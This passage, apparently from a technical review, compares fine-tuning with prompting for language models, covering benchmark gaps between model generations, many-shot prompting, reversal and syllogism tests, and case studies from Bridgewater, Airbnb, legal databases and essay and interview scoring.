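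To validate the method, Wang and Heckel ranked models on GSM8K and on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. After training, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant in the same format agreed both before and after training. Wang and Heckel also checked whether models were only adapting to the particular test questions. They trained models on half of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

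They object to supervised fine-tuning because the result depends on the dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, changing the labelled example changed accuracy by less than one point. The choice of dataset probably matters so much because reasoning datasets contain worked solutions, which teach a way of reasoning along with the format. There is also often no obvious dataset to choose, as with AIME, which has no official training set.

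Wang and Heckel then looked at models that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reportedly scored 27 points higher on average than the original. After every model received the same test-time training, that lead almost vanished. Results for a smaller model were close to those in the invented ticket example. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reportedly scored 0.6% on MATH500, and a version with reinforcement fine-tuning scored 50.0%. After test-time training, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the lead fell from 49 points to six.

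The comparison overstates the change somewhat, because the scores from before test-time training come from other teams' papers, while the later ones come from Wang and Heckel's set-up. This may be why the fine-tuned model seems to have got worse. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from a much stronger model's solutions, did keep their lead over the original Qwen models after test-time training, so their earlier training had evidently added something that practice with the task did not.

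### Does equal training reveal ability or teach it?

All of these studies give weaker and stronger models the same training and then compare them. If the weaker model catches up, it may have had the ability all along, in which case a better prompt might have closed the gap. Or it may have learned the ability from the training, in which case the stronger model was more capable beforehand, even if that was because its developer had trained it on similar tasks.

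On MMLU, the evidence mostly favours the first reading. The training questions came from other benchmarks and, as Wang and Heckel note, are largely about reading comprehension, so they can't have taught the older models much of the knowledge that MMLU tests. The cloze result is stronger evidence, because the newer models' lead disappeared without any training.

Erkan's *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* supports this reading using prompt tuning with just ten strings of numbers and 80 training steps, which can teach a model little. The share of answers in the right format rose to 90–100%, while the share with the right content stayed flat. On open-ended questions, however, a response counted as having the right content if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. Erkan gives the example of a base model that solves a problem correctly, then keeps repeating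 the question and giving other answers. This rule gives such a model full credit for content before training, so it could hide an improvement in settling on one answer.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the older models trained on 600,000 maths problems, about 80 times as many as in GSM8K's own training set. That is enough to teach a good deal of arithmetic reasoning as well as the format. If the newer models had learned the same skills in pretraining, they had a real advantage when prompted. The equal scores after fine-tuning would then show only that the older models could learn those skills too.

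Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires the benefit of practice to level off and every model to get enough training to reach that point. Otherwise, a model that began with more practice would still be ahead at the end. Older models did catch up, which suggests that they got enough training, but this doesn't show whether they had to learn something new to catch up.

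Zhang and colleagues offer another argument that training reveals existing ability. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked base models by how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in pretraining. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78), so fine-tuning didn't create the order of the models. But a model that predicts text well may also learn new tasks quickly, which would produce the same agreement. The trained scores are better described as a measure of potential, Zhang and colleagues' own word, than of hidden ability.

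This objection applies less to test-time training, because it gives the model almost no new information. Test-time training can still make a model more reliable by turning an answer it gives 44% of the time into one it nearly always gives. A user could get much of that benefit without training by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, as Medprompt does.

A more direct test would limit how much the training can change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes updating only a random fraction of a model's weights and comparing the result with control models that probably lack the behaviour being tested. If a model learns the behaviour with far fewer updated weights than the controls need, it was probably already close to showing it. Running the same test on the older models' arithmetic could help settle what their training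 on maths problems did.

### How much of the shrinkage practice explains

Among open models with equal computation, earlier training on the test task can explain essentially all of the difference between generations in the gap on MMLU and GSM8K. The GSM8K estimate is imprecise, with an unexplained lead of 0.0 points and a standard error of 3.2, so a real lead of about six points would still fit the data.

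On harder benchmarks, practice explains less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on five of them, without adapting the training data.

| Benchmark | Share of newer models' lead removed | Lead after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) | Nearly all | 0.2 points or less |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | Nearly all | 0.2 points or less |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 40% | 1.5 points, not significant |
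| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a maths set) | 33% | More than 1 point, significant |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 19% | 2.4 points, significant |

Some of the remaining lead may also come from unequal practice. The training questions mostly had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU Pro's ten options to four, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. MATH Level 5 uses far more mathematical notation than the training problems. The rest could be a real improvement in ability, but these results don't show how much of the lead comes from each.

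Earlier training on the test task explains the shrinking gap less well within a single model family. The Qwen3 models that Laskar and colleagues tested probably had similar training data, yet the gap was much smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Larger models may learn more from the same training. But their fine-tuned scores were also higher, which in the ticket example is a sign of a real difference in ability.

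The results also provide little evidence about today's frontier models. The newest of the 56 models dates from June 2024, and the analysis deliberately excludes gains from more computation. A frontier model trained with far more computation could have a small gap because of its ability, practice on the test task, or both. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune it and an older model on the same data, and few commercial developers now make that possible.

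If earlier training on similar tasks is the main reason the gap shrinks, the gap should stay large on tasks unlike anything in a developer's training data. Laskar and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since the gap was larger on Dialpad's own tasks than on public ones at every model size. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and in the amount of training data, so familiarity may explain only part of the difference.

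## The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

In most of the comparisons so far, the fine-tuned model learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the prompt contained few or none. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Several studies have tested this by giving both methods the same examples, or at least the same number.

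### A handful of examples

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning and prompting with the same number of examples but different models. Their fine-tuning recipe, T-Few, starts from T0, an 11-billion-weight version of T5 already trained on many kinds of prompted task. It freezes T0's weights and trains short lists of numbers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model. They tested T-Few on nine datasets that T0 had not trained on, including RTE and WiC, with 20 to 70 training examples for each, the same number that Brown and colleagues had put in GPT-3's prompts. T-Few averaged 72.4% and GPT-3 66.6%.

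Before this training, T0 already scored 66.9% with no examples in the prompt, about level with GPT-3, a model 16 times its size. Training added 5.5 points, which put T0 ahead of GPT-3 and removed about 17% of T0's errors. The baseline prompts contain no examples because adding them lowered T0's scores, and the baseline score is the median over a collection of ready-made prompts, not the best of them. T-Few also used more than ordinary fine-tuning. It had extra training objectives, such as making wrong answers less probable, and its added parameters had already had some training on other tasks. Removing parts of this recipe lowered the score by between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

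Mosbach and colleagues ran this test with the same model for both methods. Given the same 16 examples, prompting and fine-tuning scored about equally well. They used OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 30 billion weights. They tried ten sets of examples and up to three phrasings of each task, but did not otherwise search for a good prompt. Scores with both methods varied a lot with the choice of examples.

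Mosbach and colleagues also tested the models on HANS, a set of inference problems that includes pairs where a common shortcut fails. A model that learns inference from examples may learn to say that a text implies any claim that reuses its words. But "The judge was thanked by the lawyer," for example, does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer." The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned models scored on HANS after learning from 16 examples of RTE or MNLI.

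| OPT size | Gap with RTE examples | Gap with MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 9 |
| 13B | 11 | 8 |
| 30B | −2 | 0 |

The gap between fine-tuning and prompting appears at 6.7 billion weights and is gone at 30 billion. Prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights scored close to chance on HANS. Fine-tuned models had started to improve by that size, and the largest prompted model caught up with them. Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which an ability appears first in fine-tuned models. But the fine-tuned score also fell by about five points between 13 and 30 billion weights, perhaps because the learning rate, which was the same for all models, suited the largest one less well.

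Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generalizes better than prompting even at 30 billion weights. That result depends on saving several versions of the model during training and choosing the one that does best on HANS. They found that 50 labelled HANS examples were enough to choose well, but that is three times as many as the comparison was meant to allow.

In newer models, a few examples in the prompt can lower scores. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort news articles into four topics with zero to eight examples. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight, which raised its F1 from 0.84 to 0.90. Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, and its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two. The test had only 200 articles, and the examples came from one fixed pool and always appeared in order of topic. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to predict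 the labels nearest the end of the prompt, so a different order might have lowered the score less. Two examples also can't cover all four topics.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on MNLI and two similar datasets. A few representative examples often worked as well as or better than a larger number. A fair comparison with fine-tuning should therefore prompt the model with whatever number of the available examples works best, which may be zero.

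### Hundreds or thousands of examples

OPT had the same prompt limit as GPT-3, so even 32 examples from RTE were too many for it. By 2024, some models could fit a whole training set in the prompt. That year, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found that many-shot prompting improved on few-shot prompting for Gemini 1.5 in both classification and writing tasks, as Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) note in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*.

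Results with images were similar. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of satellite photographs was 31 points higher with the best number of examples tried than with ten. On a drug-discovery dataset, scores peaked at 40 examples and then fluctuated.

Bertsch and colleagues compared many-shot prompting with fine-tuning on five classification datasets, with between 6 and 151 categories. In one of them, Clinic-150, a model identifies what a user wants, such as rolling over a retirement account or getting a dinner suggestion. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and prompted versions of it that other developers had trained further to handle longer inputs, so this is close to a same-model comparison. They did not search for better prompt instructions.

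With the version that takes in 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 37 points. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with the best many-shot prompt, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning overtook prompting on most datasets, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

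The number of categories helps explain why the two methods tied at 16 examples in one study while prompting was still ahead at 1,000 in another. Mosbach and colleagues' tasks had two possible answers, so 16 examples meant eight of each. On Clinic-150, 1,000 examples is fewer than seven per category. Bertsch and colleagues also think fine-tuning did worst on datasets with many categories because it needed more data there.

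Their method of fine-tuning may have made this worse. They gave the model a new output layer with one output per category, which had to learn what each category meant. Mosbach and colleagues found that, with 16 examples, a model did better when it kept its original output layer and answered in words. Fine-tuning Llama-2 that way might have moved the crossing point to a smaller number of examples.

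Bertsch and colleagues also tried choosing the examples separately for each question, as Medprompt does. On Banking77, the set of bank customers' questions, a prompt with one well-chosen example scored 51.5 points higher than a prompt with one random example. With 1,500 examples in the prompt, choosing them added only 4.9 points. Methods like this need few examples in the prompt but a large labelled collection to choose from, so they should be compared with a model fine-tuned on the whole collection.

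The original Llama-2-7B, which can take in only about 4,000 tokens, reached 93.2% on Banking77 when Bertsch and colleagues put chosen examples in its prompt. The far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0% in Li and Wagle's test, where the prompt contained no examples. The tests used different samples of questions, and Bertsch and colleagues allowed only valid categories as answers. Even so, access to labelled examples probably explains much of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning on a task like this.

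Stronger models may need fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the gain came from the models learning which category names were valid. *Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that adding more examples did not reliably raise scores, and that choosing them well still mattered when the prompt held thousands. Repeating the difficult examples and showing the model its own first guesses at them gave better results.

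Too many examples in the prompt can also lower the score. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), a prompt with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, the fine-tuned scores kept rising while the prompted scores fell, sharply beyond 900 examples. Bertsch and colleagues saw no meaningful decline on their datasets, so the drop probably depends on the task and the model.

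Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a made-up mathematical operation, which no model could have practised before. The operation resembles taking a derivative. It turns $35^x$ into $x^{35}$ and $\sin(x)$ into "meep(x)", and it has its own rule for products:

$$35^x \cdot \sin(x) \;\rightarrow\; \sin(x) \cdot 35^x + x^{35} \cdot \text{meep}(x).$$

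The researchers gave each method the same number of worked examples. Prompting generally did better when there were few, but its score hardly changed as the number grew, while the fine-tuned score rose steadily. A study of this task could therefore find either method better, depending on how many examples it used.

### Facts used in a new way

The test questions in most of these studies look much like the examples. Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a model could draw conclusions from what it had learned. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash statements, either in the prompt or as training data, and asked about something that followed from them. Most of the statements used nonsense words, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

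| Task | Statements given | Conclusion tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film | The director of that film is Daphne Barrington | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Reversed comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompting somewhat ahead |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp; all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Prompting far ahead |
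| A world of invented animals and objects | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony | Prompting ahead |

On the celebrity task, the fine-tuned model scored worse than random guessing among the four names. It had learned about some celebrities with the name first and about others in both orders. When a test question gave only a description, it tended to choose the names it had been trained to produce after a description, and these were wrong. Its near-zero score therefore partly reflects which wrong names were among the options. Still, the model had failed to learn the reverse of the statements it was trained on, which researchers call the reversal curse.

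Fine-tuning did better in the world of invented animals and objects, where it scored above chance on reversed facts. The training texts gave several related facts about each thing, some of which could indirectly indicate the right answer. When the model had only one fact about a category, prompting had almost no advantage.

Lampinen and colleagues compared versions of the same model. They scored the probability of each possible answer, so neither version could work through the problem first, and the prompted version gained no advantage from written reasoning. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because too much text confused the model. They report no search for a better prompt.

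Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning on the original statements disappeared when the researchers improved the training data. They had a model read the statements in its prompt and write out what followed from them, such as "glon are less dangerous than femp", then added these conclusions to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched prompting on the celebrities and beat it on several other tests. The conclusions came from the original statements, so this took more computation but no new information from people.

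Prompting also depends on how well the model uses its prompt. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ordinary fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words lowered the larger model's prompted score. Tasks with familiar words may therefore favour prompting more than the nonsense tasks do.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar pattern with 75 invented but plausible news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. One item reports that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) · 4, or 28. The researchers tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights usually answered correctly when the news was in the prompt, but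 did poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. The two smallest models did poorly even with the news in the prompt.

Here too, better training data helped. Each model wrote questions about the news and answered them with the news in its prompt. The researchers then trained it on the questions and answers alone. In the larger models, this nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding, though it helped less with scientific discoveries, records and current events.

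When the training text put the news before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues think the news made the answers too easy to predict. An answer the model already expects adds almost nothing to the training loss, so the model learns little from it. Fine-tuning can therefore fail because of how a developer arranges the text, even when the text contains everything the model needs.

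### Learning a grammar from examples

Fine-tuning did better in a study where the models had to learn a pattern rather than a set of facts. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented small languages whose "sentences" are strings of symbols. In one language, a block can consist of 65 or 645, followed by 987 or 87, followed by 31 or 123, so 6598731 is a valid block but 6598741 is not. Whole strings contain many such blocks, and other rules govern how they fit together.

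The researchers gave 18 open models, with up to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or as training data. The prompts contained no instructions, so there was no wording to improve. The researchers then tested whether new valid strings were more predictable to each model than strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 means the model separated the two no better than chance, and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

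With 512 training strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompted models varied much more, with family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral when given up to 32 strings. With the same number of strings, most models scored higher when fine-tuned than when prompted, and the gap grew with the number of strings. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, prompting scored almost as high as fine-tuning. Prompting did worst when the language used tokens that are rare in pretraining, although the grammar was the same.

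Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on related languages, made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar. Fine-tuning lost its lead there, leaving the two methods about equal, and both did well only on the language with a single changed rule. On MNLI and HANS, by contrast, they found that fine-tuning generalized better, as Mosbach and colleagues had. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that results from natural-language tests are less reliable because models may have seen the data before, and because it is harder to tell how much a new test differs from the examples.

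The models in this study had not been trained to follow instructions, and most were several years old. Prompted models may also have become better at handling new combinations as they got larger. *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (Hosseini, Vani and colleagues, 2022) tested four families of models on translating questions about geography into database queries. When the examples in the prompt used different query structures from the test, larger models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy.

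### Why the results differ

The reversal task shows one difference between the methods. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film" raises

$$p_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{name}),$$

but the test depends on

$$p_\theta(\text{name} \mid \text{description}).$$

The training loss doesn't directly reward the second probability. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the description and read off the name next to it, so the order matters much less. When both statements of a syllogism are in the prompt, the model can use them together even if no training text combined them.

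Many-shot prompting on classification tasks seems to involve less reasoning of this kind. Bertsch and colleagues changed the model so that most examples in the prompt could draw only on nearby examples, while the test question could still draw on all of them. On Banking77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to keep 95% of the usual accuracy, so the model didn't need to combine a thousand examples into a general rule. It was probably finding examples similar to the question and using their labels, which also explains why choosing similar examples in advance worked so well. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the blocks had fewer than ten examples, so the examples did need some neighbours.

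If a prompted model works mostly by finding relevant text, it should do well when the answer depends on a few statements or similar examples, and worse when the evidence for a pattern is spread over a great many examples, as in the invented languages. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 did better with fine-tuning in *Connecting the Dots*, but fine-tuning also used far more examples there, which may matter more.

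Fine-tuning goes over the same examples many times, and the model can improve a little with each pass. Ghosh and colleagues trained for 50 passes and used the best one. When they repeated examples in the prompt, scores fell because the copies took up space that new examples could have used. This may be one reason extra data kept helping the fine-tuned models after the prompted ones had levelled off.

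### When prompting wins outright

In these studies, the fine-tuning gap is negative only when the model is good at using long or unfamiliar prompts and the examples or facts it needs fit in the prompt. The smallest Qwen models and, on some tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did not meet the first condition.

Prompting clearly beats fine-tuning on the same examples in two cases. The first is when there are only a few examples for each possible answer, as on Clinic-150. The second is when a question requires the model to reverse or combine facts and the developer has fine-tuned it on those facts as originally written. This second advantage can disappear if the developer adds the reversed or combined facts to the training data. None of these studies searched for better instructions as GEPA does, so such a search could extend prompting's lead.

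The software company with 2,000 labelled tickets, by contrast, probably has hundreds of examples of each of its three labels, even if they are unevenly distributed. On a task like that, fine-tuning on the tickets is likely to be at least as accurate as putting them in the prompt, unless the model already does so well without them that neither adds much.

Fine-tuning also takes less computation when the company has many tickets to label, because a prompted model has to process the examples as well as each new ticket. Liu, Tam and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 with 41 examples needed over 1,000 times as much computation per question as T-Few. Processing the examples accounted for a factor of about 40, and GPT-3's larger size and different design accounted for the rest. Storing the processed examples for reuse can save most of that factor of 40, but the model still has to use them for every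 answer. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 even if the scores are similar.

A developer can also train a model with labelled examples in its prompt, so that it learns both the task and how to use examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four open models on translation and on turning questions into database queries or other formal instructions. Models trained with random examples later gained little from relevant ones. Those trained only with examples similar to the question tended to copy the examples' answers, and did worse on questions with no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

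## Tasks whose rules are hard to write down

Suppose the support staff at the software company treat a ticket as urgent whenever it comes from one of a few large customers. Nobody has written this rule down, and some staff follow it without noticing. Even a very capable model couldn't work it out from a ticket and a list of labels. But a model trained on the 2,000 tickets the staff have already labelled could learn the rule, if they include enough examples of it.

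If many real tasks are like this, fine-tuning should keep an advantage on them however capable models become. This is hard to test because fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching a hidden standard like this one, but also by teaching the answer format or facts that the model lacked. A better prompt can sometimes supply the format or the facts instead.

### Bridgewater's investment documents

Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) makes the case most directly. Its five authors work at the investment firm Bridgewater, which also published the study. They tested models on six tasks that the firm's investors do in their daily work. Three tasks involve judging whether a document is relevant, for example whether a central bank's statement signals where interest rates are heading. The other three mostly involve finding where the new analysis in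 a document ends or the boilerplate begins.

Investors can easily judge whether an article is relevant, but they find it hard to explain why. They count as relevant a report that US shares fell after a threat of tariffs on China, but not an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland, although both touch on geopolitics and finance.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy with a prompt that only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. For example, models did better when they could sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. The second group includes articles such as one about a small company's IPO, which is relevant to finance but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. Such changes brought accuracy to the mid-70s, and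 the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic prompt optimization did not raise accuracy further.

A fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 84.7%, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model with better prompting. The fine-tuned model therefore scored 6.5 points higher and made 29.8% fewer errors. If the frontier model started near the 50% average, prompting gained about 28 points, or about four-fifths of the total improvement. The remaining difference mattered to Bridgewater because its investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system.

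So the experts could put much of their standard into words once they made the effort. The rest may be tacit, but the evidence is indirect. Bridgewater doesn't name the optimizers or say how long they ran, and GEPA often returns its starting prompt when it has few calls. The study also doesn't report testing a prompt with hundreds of labelled documents, which might convey a standard that nobody can state. The slow progress of newer models is better evidence. GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on these tasks but was only marginally more accurate, as one would expect if the models lacked information about the firm's preferences.

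Bridgewater first trained models on labels from outside vendors, whose staff were not experts. The models did poorly, and their written reasoning led the researchers to notice that many labels were wrong. Expert time was expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and then ran it on the same documents. If its answer differed from the label, either the document was difficult or the label was wrong, and an expert decided which. This method would miss any mistake that the vendors made consistently, because the model would learn the mistake and repeat it. The researchers cleaned only the training data this way and measured accuracy on separate documents.

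They don't report how often two investors agree, which limits the score any system could reach. If investors agreed on 92% of the answers (an invented figure), the best prompt would have scored only 13.8 points below that limit, and fine-tuning would have closed almost half of the gap.

### Qwen before and after training

The 6.5-point gap compares a fine-tuned Qwen model with a different company's prompted model. In its version of the study, Thinking Machines also reports that Qwen3-235B scored 44.8% before training. The same-model gap is therefore 39.9 points, but the prompt used for the 44.8% score isn't reported. It was probably the plain prompt, since frontier models averaged about 50% with that prompt. If the expert prompts had raised Qwen's score as much as they raised the frontier models' scores, Qwen would have scored 70% to 73% without training, and the gap would be 12 to 15 points.

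The result also depended on a carefully developed training method. Bridgewater started with standard GRPO and then made three changes. It trained on one task at a time in rotation, replaced the loss function, and added a "teacher", an earlier version of the model that keeps the current version from drifting too far. For each attempt $i$ at a question, the program computes

$$r_i = \text{reward}_i - \beta \cdot \text{avg}\left(\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}}\right), \qquad \text{adv}_i = r_i - \text{avg}(r).$$

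The first formula lowers an attempt's score if the student (the model being trained) assigns its wording a much higher probability than the teacher does, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The second is the usual GRPO comparison with the group's average. Every 20 steps, the student becomes the new teacher if its validation accuracy has reached a new high.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
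| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model, best prompt | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, full method | 84.7% |
| Full method without rotating the tasks | 72.2% |
| Full method without the new loss function | 74.6% |
| Full method without a teacher | 72.4% |
| Full method with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

With standard GRPO, the fine-tuned model would have scored almost five points below the best prompted model. Leaving out any one of the three main changes would also have put it below that model. A firm with a similar task and an ordinary training run could therefore conclude that prompting works better than fine-tuning. Thinking Machines sells the service on which Bridgewater trained the model, so it has an interest in the result, but the table at least shows how much effort the result took.

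### A policy that fits in a prompt

Airbnb has a comparable task, but its staff managed to write the rules down. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026) describes a classifier that checks whether content breaks the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency. On 10,000 test examples, Gemma4-E2B, a small open model, had an F1 of 0.563 with a prompt of about 400 words. Fine-tuning the same model on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples raised its F1 to 0.902, a gain of about 34 points.

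They also wrote a 2,700-word prompt that described each kind of violation, with worked examples and common false alarms. This raised the scores of the commercial generative models by one to three points, enough for the best of them to roughly match the fine-tuned classifier. These models were already close. With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 (the share of its alarms that were right) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of violations it caught), which gives

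$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.82 \times 0.96}{0.82 + 0.96} \approx 0.88.$$

The longer prompt helped only modestly for models fast enough to answer within Airbnb's 200-millisecond limit, and a large gap remained. A frontier model could apply the written policy about as well as the small model could after training, so the policy was not too subtle to write down.

This fits the view that the gap shrinks as models improve, at least when someone can state the standard. But Gibson and Elmalaha did not fine-tune a frontier model, so doing so might still raise its score beyond what prompting achieves. The classifier's F1 is also slightly inflated, because they reported it at the best cut-off on the test data, while most commercial models gave only a yes or no, with no cut-off to adjust. Airbnb fine-tuned mainly for speed and cost, since at its volume the frontier models cost about a hundred times as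 much to run.

### Legal databases and their coders

*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) tested GPT-4 on one difficult task that involved labelling court opinions, with a description of each class in the prompt. GPT-4's macro F1 was 0.22, which was 0.48 below a fine-tuned model's. The comparison was between different models and used an early GPT-4, but later studies also found large gaps.

The first version of *Lawma*, from July 2024, covered 260 such tasks and found that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model usually beat a prompted GPT-4 by more than ten points. The final version (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% when prompted and 87% after fine-tuning on all the tasks together. Fine-tuning therefore added 28 points and removed about 68% of the model's errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted model, scored 78%.

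The prompts closely followed the databases' own definitions. For the question about precedents, the definition included opinions that call a precedent "no longer good law" but excluded those that merely distinguish it from the present case. The researchers compared direct answers, 15 labelled examples and chain-of-thought prompting on Llama models, but did no other prompt tuning. Chain-of-thought prompting worked best for the larger models, and the 70B model gained nothing from the examples. Few examples fit in a prompt because court opinions are long.

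The prompt already included the written definitions, so some of the remaining gap may come from coders' habits that the definitions leave out. The differences were largest on tasks like judging whether a lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, where the fine-tuned model beat Claude by 30 points and Claude did no better than always giving the most common label. A coder has to decide how a particular legal issue maps onto political debates, and a short definition can't cover every case.

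Another experiment helps to separate the effect of learning the Supreme Court labels from that of general practice with legal labelling. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B only on cases from the Courts of Appeals and tested it on Supreme Court tasks. Accuracy rose by up to 18.8 points, although part of the gain disappeared with more training. The model had learned something general, perhaps the answer format or how to find the relevant passage in a long opinion. But it scored only 51.6%, against 82.4% for the model trained on both databases. The 30.9-point difference probably comes from learning what is specific to the Supreme Court labels.

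Across ten important tasks, training on a few hundred examples or fewer was often enough. With at most 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B matched or beat Claude on seven of the ten. Claude's scores came from only 100 test cases per task, so they are imprecise. Even the fine-tuned models agreed with the human coders less often than the coders agreed with each other.

The gap persists in more recent models. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applied two stages of legal training to two models of similar size. On the ChJG-Bench benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.337 to 0.645 and the newer Qwen3-8B from 0.641 to 0.779. The newer model gained less than half as many points, but training removed 38% of its shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 46% for the older one.

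### Learning how strictly to mark

A rubric can define good writing or empathy in detail without making clear how strict the marker should be. In the essay-scoring study *When Rubrics Change*, training on about 350 essays, each scored under four rubrics, raised a model's F1 from 0.222 to 0.353. The test used other essays and two other rubrics, so the model can't have learned how markers applied those two.

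The fine-tuned model seems to have learned how the graders used the scale. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B gave most essays one of a few common scores, while the fine-tuned model used more of the five levels. A few scored essays in the prompt might have taught the prompted model the same thing. The fine-tuned model also wrote a justification before each score, while the prompted one gave only the score. GPT-5, prompted without examples but asked for a justification, reached 0.450, so a stronger model did better without fine-tuning.

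Scored examples made a large difference in a study of admissions interviews. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 transcribed answers from applicants to healthcare courses. Human experts had marked each answer from 1 to 7 on criteria such as empathy. The study measures agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

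Models tended to mark too generously. On one interview question, Llama 3.1 405B reached an agreement of 0.215 with no examples. Showing it a low-scoring, a middling and a high-scoring answer raised this to 0.363, while three answers from the same end of the scale helped less. Adding a fourth example made the results worse. The researchers then used one prompt to clean up the transcript and nine others to score one criterion each, with three examples chosen for that criterion. This raised agreement to 0.533.

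With these prompts, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.621 over all four interview questions, and the best fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.316. Huynh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works well with detailed rubrics but struggles with abstract, subjective criteria. Bridgewater takes almost the opposite view, that training is most useful for judgements experts can't explain.

The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because the prompted model was much larger than the fine-tuned one. GPT-5 scored only 0.432 with the same prompts, so the choice of prompted model alone can change the result by 0.19. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 800 answers, used one learning rate, and trained a compressed version of Llama to save memory. They did not fine-tune Maverick or report the final prompts' score on the 8B model. Every system was also at a disadvantage because the human experts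 had watched the interviews on video.

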